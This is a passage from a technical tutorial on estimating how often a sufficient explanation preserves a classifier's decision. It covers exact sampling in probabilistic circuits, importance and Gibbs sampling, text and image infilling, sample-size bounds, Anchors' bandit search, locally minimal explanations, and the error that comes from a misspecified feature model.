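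The four-sensor model is a small circuit with a single sum node at the top. The sum node's two children, each with weight 0.5, are product nodes for "intrusion" and "no intrusion", and each product node has four leaves, one per sensor. The sensors are independent within each branch but not in the circuit as a whole, because a + from one sensor makes the intrusion branch more likely, which makes a + from the others more likely too. Larger circuits with many layers of sum and product nodes can represent complicated dependencies between features.

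Exact conditioning relies on the circuit being decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the children of every product node share no features, so two children can't draw conflicting values for the same feature. It is smooth if the children of every sum node involve the same features, so no feature is left without a value whichever child the sampler chooses.

These properties also make it easy to compute Pr(z), which is a sum over all completions. One sets the leaf of every unfixed feature to 1 and evaluates the circuit once. This works because the probabilities in a leaf add up to 1 and, in a decomposable circuit, one can sum over each feature separately inside the product that contains it. It can fail if the circuit is not decomposable, such as when a product node has two leaves for the same fair coin. The node gives 1/4 for heads and 1/4 for tails, a total of 1/2, but setting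 both leaves to 1 gives 1. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019) state in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* that, for circuits with both properties, computing the probability of a partial input takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

### Sampling in two passes

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models*, set out the algorithm for drawing completions from a circuit. It starts with an upward pass that computes, for every node, how probable the fixed features are according to that node. For S1 = S2 = +, the calculation is:

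| | Intrusion | No intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf for S1 = + | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Leaf for S2 = + | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Leaf for S3 (unfixed) | 1 | 1 |
| Leaf for S4 (unfixed) | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the product node | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| Old weight × value | 0.15125 | 0.10125 |
| New weight | 0.599 | 0.401 |

The two entries in the second-to-last row add up to 0.2525, which is Pr(z). Dividing each by this total gives the new weights.

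A downward pass then draws a completion. At a sum node, the sampler picks one child at random according to the new weights. At a product node, it continues to all the children. At the leaf of an unfixed feature, it draws a value. Suppose the sampler picks "no intrusion", which happens with probability 0.401. It then draws + for S3 with probability 0.40 and + for S4 with probability 0.35. If the result is − for S3 and + for S4, the completion is (+, +, −, +). The sampler discards the choice of branch, since only the readings are features. The classifier scores the completion at 0.649, so the decision stays positive.

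In a deeper circuit, every sum node gets new weights in the same way. If θ_N is the old weight of child N and N(z) is the child's value in the upward pass, the new weight is

θ_N · N(z) / Σ θ_N′ · N′(z)

where the sum runs over all children N′ of the node. This is Bayes' rule, with the old weight as the prior probability of choosing the child and N(z) as the likelihood of the fixed features. Peharz shows that a circuit with these weights represents Pr(m | z) exactly, so the draws have no approximation error beyond the rounding of numbers. They are also independent, because every downward pass makes fresh random choices.

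This sampling also takes little computation. One upward pass is enough for all the draws for an explanation, and each downward pass visits only part of the circuit. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes the visited part as a tree in which every sum node has a single branch. A small Pr(z), even one in 130,000, does not slow the sampling.

The SDP itself remains hard to compute exactly, because the circuit describes only the features. The classifier still has to run on every draw.

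### Can a circuit describe realistic data?

The two structural properties limit what a circuit of a given size can represent. Peharz notes that a large enough circuit can approximate any distribution, but the size needed can be exponential. Translating a Bayesian network into a circuit carries the same risk, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that translating a logical formula does too. Wang and colleagues avoid the translation by learning the circuit from data. They can then choose its size, but a circuit that is too small will fit the data poorly.

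Learned circuits have become much larger since then, and Yang mentions some with millions or even billions of parameters. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) increased the number of states in hidden Markov models from about 33,000 to 524,000 by replacing the full table of connections between states with a sparse one. These models, which generate a sequence by moving between hidden states and emitting one symbol per step, are smooth and decomposable circuits by construction.

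On text8, a dataset of English text split into single characters, the larger circuit needs 1.57 bits to encode each character (fewer is better), compared with 1.69 for the older model and at most 1.47 for the best diffusion model in the comparison. The circuit generates 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, while another diffusion model, which predicts slightly worse than the circuit, takes 3.6 seconds. The circuit's predictions trail the best diffusion model's by much more on text made of words and word pieces. Its perplexity there, roughly the number of equally likely options it leaves for the next piece, is 190, compared with at most 40 for the best diffusion model.

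For the image results, Zhang and colleagues trained their circuits on patches of 8 × 8 pixels, not on whole images. Completing a whole image with such a model would treat the patches as independent, so fixed pixels in one patch would have no influence on the others. Estimating an SDP for a whole image therefore requires a model that links the patches.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness on text to two causes in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*. A circuit predicts the next word by averaging a limited number of distributions, which makes it hard to put nearly all the probability on one word. It also combines the features in a fixed order, while a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can vary which words it connects from sentence to sentence. When they changed the output of a hidden Markov model so that it no longer averaged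 probabilities, the model performed about as well as a small transformer on a newspaper dataset, though not on a larger sample of Wikipedia. But the changed model is no longer made only of sums and products, so the two passes do not apply to it. For now, better text models generally cannot be conditioned exactly.

### Weighting the draws

If exact conditional samples are unavailable, one option is to draw from a different distribution and correct for the difference. This is importance weighting. One draws m₁, …, mₙ from a convenient distribution q, called the proposal, and gives each draw the weight

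wᵢ = Pr(z, mᵢ) / q(mᵢ)

The estimate of the SDP is the total weight of the draws that keep the decision, divided by the total weight of all draws:

Σ wᵢ · [C(zmᵢ) = C(x)] / Σ wᵢ

The estimate requires the joint probability Pr(z, m) of each completion, which a normalizing flow provides but a generative adversarial network does not. It does not require Pr(z), which cancels from the numerator and denominator. The proposal must also be able to produce every completion that has a positive probability.

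For a Bayesian network, a simple version draws each unfixed variable after its parents and weights the sample by the probability of the fixed values given their parents. In the intrusion detector, this means drawing "intrusion" or "no intrusion" with probability 0.5 each, then drawing S3 and S4. The weight is 0.3025 for an intrusion and 0.2025 otherwise, which are the values of the two product nodes in the circuit.

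Uneven weights make a set of draws less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². With 1,000 draws, half from each branch, it is 962, so the weighted draws give an estimate about as precise as 962 exact draws would. Rejection sampling would have kept only about 250 of the 1,000. But if one draw out of 10,000 has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0.0001, the effective sample size is only about 4. Weights this uneven arise easily when many features are fixed, because a draw made without regard to those features will rarely fit them well.

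The draws are independent and take little compute, and the estimate approaches the true SDP as n grows, although it has a small bias for any finite n. The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high, because the weights may all be similar if every draw misses the region where most of the probability lies.

### Moving from one completion to the next

Markov chain methods start from one completion and change it repeatedly. Gibbs sampling, the simplest of these methods for discrete features, picks an unfixed feature and redraws it given the current values of all the others. This requires only the relative probabilities of completions that differ in that feature, so again Pr(z) doesn't have to be computed. If the chain can reach every possible completion, its draws follow Pr(m | z) in the long run. The original input x is a convenient starting point because it is already a completion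 of z.

Successive draws are not independent, however, and the chain may need many updates before its draws represent the target distribution. Suppose two binary features are unfixed. They are both 1 with probability 0.4995, both 0 with probability 0.4995, and different with probability 0.001. The decision is positive when both are 1 and negative when both are 0, so the SDP of a positive decision is about 0.5. If the chain starts at (1, 1), each update redraws one feature while the other is still 1, and has only a 0.001 chance of changing it. The chain therefore stays at (1, 1) for about 1,000 updates on average, and an estimate from the first 200 will probably give an SDP of 1.

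This error is particularly harmful when the chain starts from x. The decision on x is the one being explained, so a chain that has not moved far from x will tend to overstate the SDP. Running several chains from different completions helps reveal the problem, if other completions can be found.

### Filling gaps in text

Modern language models are much better models of text than circuits are, but whether they can sample the missing words exactly in step 2 depends on where the fixed words are. An autoregressive model generates text from left to right and computes the probability of each word given the words before it. If the explanation fixes the beginning of a sentence, ordinary generation therefore draws exact, independent samples from Pr(m | z).

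A fixed word further to the right changes this. The correct probability of the next word is then proportional to

Pr(next word | words so far) × Pr(later fixed words | words so far and next word)

and the second factor is a sum over every text that could fill the gap. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that any general exact method that adjusts a fixed left-to-right model in this way has to compute #P-hard quantities. Simply generating the missing words from left to right and inserting the fixed ones where they belong ignores the second factor. One can use such texts as importance-weighted draws, with the probability of the fixed words as the weight, but the weights become very uneven when many words are fixed.

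Another solution is to train a model to fill gaps. As *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* observes, this changes the model instead of conditioning the original one. That need not be a problem for the SDP, which requires only some distribution over the completions of z. But an infilling model's distributions for different sets of fixed words may not all come from a single joint distribution, and this inconsistency may account for part of the difference between two explanations' scores.

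Masked language models and diffusion language models can use the words on both sides of a gap. They save time by filling several gaps at once, but Li and colleagues point out that the models then choose each word independently of the others. In their example, two words are missing after "He is from", and a model that could fill the gaps with "San Diego" or "New York" may produce "San York". If the two cities were equally likely, half of the completions would be "San York" or "New Diego", and the estimated SDP would depend on how the classifier treats places that do not exist.

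Filling one gap at a time avoids this but requires one run of the network per word. Li and colleagues instead add a small circuit that links the words chosen in the same step. They multiply the network's independent predictions by the circuit's distribution, and an upward pass computes the total needed to turn the product back into probabilities. With 64 generation steps, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 34.0% to 56.4%. Accuracy on these problems tests whether the text makes sense, so a sampler could score well and still produce some completions far too often.

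### Filling gaps in images

Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it gradually over many steps. To fill in part of an image, one can add that step's amount of noise to the known pixels at every step and paste them over the model's version. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) explains that this is only approximate because the noise is added to the known pixels without regard to what the model has generated around them, so the two parts may not fit together. Draws that each start from fresh noise are independent, but they do not follow Pr(m | z), and a more powerful model does not remove the error.

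Other methods differ mainly in how they impose the known pixels. *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* (2025) treats them as measurements with a small random error, so the task becomes sampling from the distribution of images given those measurements. *LanPaint* (2025) runs a Markov chain within each diffusion step to make the known and generated pixels agree, and approaches the exact conditional distribution as the chain gets longer. In one experiment, the chain takes ten steps per diffusion step. If each chain step requires one network run, 50 diffusion steps take 500 runs per completion, or five million for 10,000 completions. Faster samplers may distort the distribution. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) cites evidence that one popular shortcut produces extreme values too often.

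*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) already uses this kind of infilling to test explanations. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the pixels that an explanation marks as important, then checks whether the classifier switches to its second choice. An SDP test does the reverse, keeping the important pixels and redrawing the rest. The paper also steers the repainting toward a particular class, so the results are not samples from Pr(m | z).

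Stable Diffusion has trouble with scattered single pixels, so the test works with patches 16 pixels wide. It also repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. These limits would matter even more for the SDP, because an explanation can fix 30 separate pixels of a handwritten digit, which leaves 96% of the image to redraw.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a language model lists scenarios for what the hidden region might contain and gives each a probability. An image generator then paints scenarios sampled from that list. This may make it easier to cover very different possibilities than running one generator repeatedly. But the probabilities the language model states may not match how often each scenario occurs in the data. Any error in them would carry over to an SDP estimated from these images,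 and generating more images would not remove it.

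## How many samples are enough?

Suppose one draws n independent completions from the conditioned model and reports the share that keep the decision. The error of this estimate depends only on n and on the SDP itself, called p here. Count a completion as 1 if it keeps the decision and 0 if it flips it. The average of these values is p, and their variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n draws has variance np(1−p), and dividing the sum by n divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

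√(p(1−p)/n)

For the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed at +, p is 0.530, so an estimate from 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.005. About 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, or between 0.520 and 0.540. At an SDP of 0.99, the standard error would be 0.001, because almost all draws would give the same decision. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

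### A sample size that works for any SDP

The formula contains the unknown p. We can substitute the estimate for p, but this is unreliable when p is near 1. If every draw keeps the decision, the estimated standard error is 0, as if the SDP were known exactly.

Hoeffding's inequality does not need p. It limits the probability that the estimate p̂ is off by ε or more:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

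The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive s, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε only if e^(sn(p̂−p)) reaches e^(snε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The average here is a product of n factors, one per draw, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because the draws lie between 0 and 1. The probability that p̂ is too high by at least ε is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, and adding the two gives the 2 in front.

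If α is the acceptable risk of error, setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

| Margin ε | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 740 | 1,500 |
| ±0.01 | 18,400 | 38,000 |
| ±0.001 | 1.84 million | 3.80 million |

Raising the confidence level adds relatively few draws because α appears inside a logarithm, but each extra decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many. The required number of draws does not depend on the number of features, so an image with 784 pixels needs as many as the four sensors do, although each draw takes longer.

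Solving the formula for the margin gives ±0.014 for the 10,000 draws that Wang and colleagues use per explanation. This is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, p = 1/2. Even in that case, the usual normal approximation requires only 9,600 draws for a margin of ±0.01, and at p = 0.99 it requires about 380.

### When every draw agrees

Most explanations worth showing have an SDP near 1, where Hoeffding's margin is most excessive. Exact binomial limits are tighter there. The 95% lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of at least as many agreeing draws as were observed is 5%. If all n draws agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the limit solves pⁿ = 0.05. For 10,000 draws, it is 0.9997. Agreement on all 10,000 draws does not justify reporting an SDP of 1, because an explanation that fails on three completions in 10,000 would still produce that result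 about one time in twenty.

When all n draws agree, the exact lower limit is approximately 1 − 3/n. If 9,990 of 10,000 draws agree, the exact limit is 0.9983, while the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives only 0.987. The exact limit requires no further assumptions or draws, so there is little reason to report the Hoeffding figure after sampling. Hoeffding's formula is more useful beforehand, for deciding how many draws to make.

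Both calculations assume independent, unweighted draws from the conditioned model. If successive Gibbs draws are so similar that 10,000 of them carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the Hoeffding margin should be roughly ±0.14, but the formula still gives ±0.014 when 10,000 is used as the sample size.

### An SDP close to the required value

Often we only need to know whether the SDP reaches a required value δ. If the SDP is 0.99 and δ is 0.90, a margin of 0.09 is enough, and 230 draws provide it. If the SDP lies within 0.001 of δ, the margin has to shrink to 0.001, which takes about 1.8 million draws by Hoeffding's formula. The digit-image sampler makes 10,000 draws per second, so a single explanation would take three minutes, plus the time to run the classifier.

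A sharper calculation somewhat reduces the number of draws needed. Near 0.95 the variance is about a fifth of its maximum, and under the normal approximation about 180,000 draws would be enough. But the required number still grows with the inverse square of the distance between the SDP and δ, and no number is enough if the two are equal.

Accepting either answer when the SDP falls in a small gap below δ avoids the problem. Subercaseaux and colleagues also avoid it by choosing the target at random, so that it lands within a distance h of a given candidate's SDP with probability at most h/ε. This removes the cases that are impossible to decide, but the difficult ones still need many draws. For the target to be unlikely to land within h of the SDP of any candidate in their search, h has to be small. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, h is below 0.0002, which is why the algorithm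 needs so many draws.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose an explanation fails on one completion in 10,000. The probability that 10,000 draws contain no failure is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about a million draws, which would produce roughly a hundred failures.

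None of this matters for a required SDP of 0.95, since a failure rate of 0.0001 is far below the permitted 0.05. It matters if the explanation is meant to make the decision nearly certain, or if a flipped decision would have serious consequences.

The same arithmetic applies when measuring how likely a language model is to reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 300 samples to detect a probability of 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 100,000 to estimate a probability of 0.001 reliably.

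Importance sampling can reduce the number of draws needed by deliberately making failures more common. Suppose the decision flips only when four independent unfixed features all take an unusual value, each with probability 0.1. The failure probability is then 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Drawing each unusual value with probability 0.5 instead makes one draw in 16 a failure on average. To correct for the change, each failure gets the weight (0.1/0.5)⁴, or 0.0016, and every other draw counts as zero. The expected average over all draws is 0.0016/16 = 0.0001, which equals the true failure probability. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 4% of that probability. Plain sampling would need nearly seven million draws for the same precision.

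Altering the draws this way requires knowing where the failures are. Suppose the decision also flips in an unrelated situation that has probability 0.0001. The altered draws reach that situation no more often than plain ones do, and they miss it completely with probability 0.37. When they miss it, the estimate is about half the true failure probability, and the small standard error does not reflect the missed failures.

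Splitting approaches the failures in stages, using the classifier's score. For a positive decision, one chooses a series of falling score levels that ends at the threshold, so that about a tenth of the completions fall below the first level, a tenth of those fall below the next, and so on. At each stage, one keeps the completions below the level, copies them, and varies the copies with a Markov chain that rejects any move back above the level. Four stages with a fraction of 0.1 each give a failure probability of 0.0001. With 1,000 completions per stage, the standard error would ideally be about 19% of that probability. Plain sampling needs about 280,000 draws to get the same error. Splitting doesn't require knowing in advance where the failures are, but the score has to fall gradually on the way to them. The chain can also get stuck in one region, like the Gibbs sampler that stayed at (1,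 1).

For sufficient explanations, these methods are still mostly at the planning stage. Yang notes that plain Monte Carlo performs poorly on rare events, lists better rare-event sampling as work in progress for October 2025 to January 2026, and schedules "advanced Monte Carlo approximation methods" for 2026 and 2027.

Cooper and colleagues search for likely near-copies of the passage and add up their probabilities instead of sampling. The total is a guaranteed lower bound because every text they count is a near-copy. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

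One could do the same for an explanation by searching for probable completions that flip the decision and adding up their probabilities, which a probabilistic circuit can compute exactly. The total would be a lower bound on the failure rate, so it could prove that an explanation falls short of δ but not that the explanation reaches δ.

### Picking the best of many estimates

When a search compares many explanations, the one with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly by chance. Suppose 100 candidates all have an SDP of 0.90 and each gets 1,000 draws. The standard error is 0.0095, and the highest of the 100 estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high, at 0.924. If the required SDP is 0.92, the search will usually accept an explanation whose SDP is too low, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

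One remedy is to make every estimate accurate enough that all of them hold at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of M estimates is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate error probabilities. Each estimate may therefore have an error probability of only α/M, and the sample size becomes

n = ln(2M/α)/(2ε²)

Suppose a beam search on digit images keeps the best five explanations of each size and extends each by one pixel in every possible way. With 784 pixels and explanations of up to 30 pixels, it examines at most 784 × 5 × 30 = 117,600 candidates. For all the estimates to be within ±0.01 at once with 95% confidence, each candidate needs about 76,800 draws. This is about four times the number for a single candidate, because the draws needed per candidate grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Testing all 117,600 candidates takes about nine billion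 draws, or more than ten days at 10,000 draws per second.

The union bound is valid even when the candidates at one level depend on the estimates from the previous level, as long as every new candidate gets its own samples. Subercaseaux and colleagues do this in their binary search, drawing new samples at each step.

Searching with rough estimates and then testing the final explanation on fresh draws takes much less computation. Because the fresh draws weren't used to choose the explanation, they don't bias its estimate upward, and the usual 18,400 give a margin of ±0.01. If the explanation fails the test and one moves on to the runner-up, the formula has to account for the number of tests. Allowing for five tests raises the requirement to 26,500 draws per test. Fresh draws make the reported SDP trustworthy, but they don't improve the search, and the rough estimates may already have led it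 to discard a better explanation.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their beam search ranks candidates by expected prediction instead of a sampled SDP, and they sample only after the explanation is finished.

### How Anchors spends its draws

Giving every candidate the same number of draws is wasteful when most candidates are plainly bad. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a search that concentrates its draws on the candidates that are hardest to rank. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "married, lives in the US, works more than 45 hours a week", and that should preserve the decision with probability at least 0.95. Unlike the explanations discussed so far, an anchor can restrict a feature to a range instead of fixing it to an exact value.

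The probability is an SDP whose completions come from what Ribeiro and colleagues call a perturbation distribution. For text, they replace the words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, preferring similar ones. For tables, they keep the features in the anchor and fill in the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For images, they paste another image over the segments the anchor leaves out.

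The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition per round. Choosing the best condition is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts. Each possible extension of the rule is a machine. Playing it means drawing a completion and running the classifier, and the reward is 1 if the decision stays the same.

Statisticians have worked on finding the best machine since the 1950s, according to *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014). An early method from 1964 discards the candidates one after another and samples the survivors equally. Anchors uses a more selective algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, who compared such "smart sampling" with elimination and found strong evidence in its favour. It works as follows:

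1. Compute an estimate, a lower limit and an upper limit for every candidate's SDP.
2. Find the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the challenger, which has the highest upper limit among the others.
3. Draw one more completion for each of these two and update their limits.
4. Stop if the challenger's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit. Otherwise go back to step 2.

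A hopeless candidate gets few draws, because its upper limit soon drops too low for it to be the challenger.

The "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For an estimate p̂ and a possible true value q, it is

kl(p̂, q) = p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))

The limits enclose all values q for which n · kl(p̂, q) is at most some level β. They are much tighter than Hoeffding's when p̂ is near 1. If 990 of 1,000 draws agree, so p̂ is 0.99, and β is 5, the limits are 0.977 and 0.997. Hoeffding's inequality at the same level gives 0.94 and 1.04, and a probability can't exceed 1.

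β must account for the algorithm checking its limits repeatedly and stopping as soon as they separate. An ordinary 95% limit is valid for one check after a fixed number of draws. With enough checks, it will eventually exclude the true value by chance. For this reason, the software version of Anchors documented in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module* computes β from the number of candidates, the number of steps so far and the permitted error.

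Once KL-LUCB has picked a rule, Anchors checks whether the rule's precision reaches 0.95. It keeps drawing samples as long as 0.95 lies between the lower and upper confidence limits. The full version keeps the ten best rules per round instead of one. Among those that pass the check, it returns the rule with the greatest coverage, the probability that the rule applies to a random input.

With the settings that Ribeiro and colleagues use, an error probability of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the simple version ensures that in any one round the chosen rule's SDP is within 0.1 of the best candidate's with probability at least 0.95. A rule with an SDP of 0.86 may therefore be chosen over one with 0.95. When the search keeps ten rules, the guarantee is that the worst of them has an SDP within 0.1 of the worst of the true top ten. Both guarantees apply to a single round, so over five rounds the 5% risks can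 add up to 25%. Neither ensures that the final rule is the shortest or has the greatest coverage possible.

The final check provides a separate guarantee that the returned rule's SDP reaches 0.95 with high probability. Seldon's version has a default margin of 0.05, so with a requirement of 0.95, sampling can stop once the lower limit passes 0.90.

All of these probabilities refer to the perturbation distribution, so even correct values can be a poor guide to realistic completions. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities for anchors on digit images were well below 0.95 when a learned model redrew the remaining pixels.

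Telling two nearly equal candidates apart can also take a very large number of draws. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising ε or the allowed error probability, or capping the number of draws, in such cases. Their own explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes to compute.

### Dropping features one at a time

A search can also run in the opposite direction, starting with all features and dropping unnecessary ones. This search can stop too early even with perfect estimates, because adding a feature can lower the SDP. In the earlier example with three binary features, it keeps all three even though the empty explanation also qualifies.

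Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva accept this limitation in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023). They call an explanation locally minimal if it reaches the required SDP and dropping any single feature would bring the SDP below that level. Their algorithm goes through the features once, estimates the SDP without each one, and drops the feature if the estimate is high enough. It redraws the unfixed features uniformly, so every combination of their values is equally likely regardless of the data.

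The order in which the algorithm tries the features can change the result. In an example from Izza and colleagues, a decision tree has three features and the required SDP is 0.70:

| Fixed features | SDP |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.70 |

If the algorithm tries to drop feature 3 first, it succeeds and ends with features 1 and 2. If it tries feature 1 and then feature 2, it drops both and ends with feature 3 alone. Feature 3 alone meets the required value exactly, so a sampled estimate would accept it only about half the time. To get shorter explanations, Izza and colleagues score each feature by sampling and try to drop the lowest-scoring features first.

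One pass may not even produce a locally minimal explanation. Suppose a shop rejects only orders billed at home and delivered abroad. Half of all orders have a billing address abroad and, independently, one in ten has a delivery address abroad. The required SDP is 0.90, and the order to explain has both addresses abroad, so the shop approves it. The algorithm first tries to drop the billing address, but keeps it because the SDP is only 0.50 with just the delivery address fixed. It then drops the delivery address, because the shop approves every order billed abroad. The billing address is now unnecessary too, since the SDP is 0.95 with nothing fixed, but the algorithm doesn't test it again. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix this, but would require more tests.

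The guarantee on the SDP holds whether or not the explanation is minimal. For d features, each test gets an error probability of α/d, so by the union bound the final explanation has an SDP of at least δ − ε with probability at least 1 − α. On a 784-pixel image, a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 51,800 draws per test and 41 million in total, compared with nine billion for the beam search.

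The method does well in practice. Izza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on decision trees in which 99.8% of locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal. On each of the eight datasets in their own comparison, the explanations were on average at most 0.2 features longer than the smallest possible ones.

They then applied the sampling method to random forests on 17 datasets, starting from strictly sufficient explanations and requiring an SDP of 0.95. On "ionosphere", a set of radar measurements with 34 features, the average explanation shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9. On an artificial dataset where the answer depends on the parity of several features, it shrank only from 6.8 to 6.4, as expected when almost any change can flip the decision. Average running times were below seven seconds.

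For neural networks with a required SDP of 0.99, Izza and colleagues replaced sampling with approximate model counting, which estimates how many assignments satisfy a logical formula. For networks that tell a 0 from an 8, explanations shrank from 29 pixels to 10, but an explanation took almost six minutes on average and 11 of 100 runs timed out. The counter's error is at most a factor of 1 + ε, which they describe as stronger than a margin of ±ε. The two are almost the same near an SDP of 1. The factor would be an advantage if the program counted the completions that flip the decision, because it would then limit the relative error of a small failure rate.

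### Revealing features instead of redrawing them

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the same sample-size formulas in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, but they measure something quite different from the SDP. They set every feature outside the explanation to zero, then restore a few of those features, chosen at random, to their original values and check whether the prediction changes. In one example, a classifier recognizes a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts of the image in the explanation, but predicts "coral reef" when three more parts are revealed.

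Their "stability rate" at radius r is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one reveals at most r extra features, with every selection equally likely. There are far more large selections than small ones, so most draws reveal close to r features. In their image experiments, an explanation contains 49 of 196 patches, so at r = 2 there are 10,879 selections, and 98.6% of them reveal exactly two extra patches.

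To estimate this rate within ε, Jin and colleagues use Hoeffding's formula, which gives the familiar 18,400 draws for ±0.01 at 95% confidence. If every draw agrees, a smaller number is enough:

n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − ε)

This is the exact binomial limit solved for n. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, it requires 299 draws. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to certify "hard stability", in which no selection changes the prediction, but 299 agreeing draws establish only that at most 1% of selections change it. At r = 2 in the image experiments, up to 108 selections could still change it.

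The method works with any classifier. The earlier certificates for hard stability apply only to a smoothed version of the classifier, which averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs and is less accurate as a result. On image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring features, had the highest stability rates. On RoBERTa, a language model, the differences between explanation methods were less clear.

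A perfect stability rate does not imply a high SDP. In the intrusion detector example, all four sensors read + and the explanation fixes S1 and S2. If a hidden sensor contributes nothing to the log-odds, the two fixed readings give 0.401, which is above the threshold of 0.201. Revealing S3 or S4 can only raise the score, since both read +, so the stability rate is 1 at every radius. But the SDP is 0.530, because redrawing S3 and S4 often turns one or both of them to −.

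## What if the model of the features is wrong?

An estimated SDP can be wrong because there were too few draws or because the draws came from a faulty model. More draws fix only the first problem, because they bring the estimate closer to the SDP under the model, which may differ from the SDP in the real data. Wang and colleagues assume that they have an accurate model of the features, but the circuit they use for 784-pixel images has only 5,916 parameters.

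In the intrusion detector with S1 and S2 fixed at +, the feature model gives an SDP of 0.530. Suppose S3 and S4 behave a little differently in real use:

| S3 | S4 | Decision | Probability in the model | Probability in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | positive | 0.290 | 0.250 |
| + | − | negative | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| − | + | positive | 0.240 | 0.200 |
| − | − | negative | 0.240 | 0.280 |

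The real SDP is 0.450, so the decision flips more often than not. A million draws from the model would give about 0.530 with a margin of ±0.001, which excludes the true value. Methods that avoid sampling have the same problem if they use the same model. The expected log-odds are 0.454 under the model but 0.356 in reality. A lower bound computed from 0.454 applies to the model's SDP and can exceed the real one.

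### How much two models can disagree

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For two conditioned models P and Q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |P(m | z) − Q(m | z)|

It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of completions. The SDP is the probability of one such set, the completions that keep the decision, so

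|SDP under P − SDP under Q| ≤ TV

In the table, the four differences are 0.04 each, so the distance is 0.08. This equals the gap between 0.530 and 0.450, because the model assigns too much probability to exactly the completions that keep the decision. A classifier that depended only on S3 would have the same SDP in both columns, since S3 reads + with probability 0.520 in each. The distance is therefore the largest gap in SDP over all classifiers.

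Sampling error adds to this model error. If the decision stays the same in all 10,000 draws, the model's SDP is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence. But if the conditioned model is only known to be within 0.05 of reality, the real SDP could be as low as 0.95, and more draws would not change that.

### Rare explanations magnify the error

The SDP depends on the feature model conditioned on the fixed features z, but developers usually judge the model by how well it fits whole records. If the full distributions are a distance ε apart, the conditioned ones can be as far apart as ε/Pr(z). Suppose z has probability 0.01 and the model wrongly moves 0.002 of probability from one completion of z to another. The full distributions are then only 0.002 apart, but conditioning divides the probabilities by 0.01, so the conditioned distributions are 0.2 apart.

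For the two-feature explanations of census records, Pr(z) is typically about one in 48, so an overall distance of 0.001 guarantees a conditioned distance of at most 0.048. For the 30-pixel explanations of digits, Pr(z) is about one in 130,000, and the same overall distance guarantees nothing. Limiting the error in the SDP to 0.01 would require an overall distance below 0.00000008, which is too small to verify with a dataset of ordinary size.

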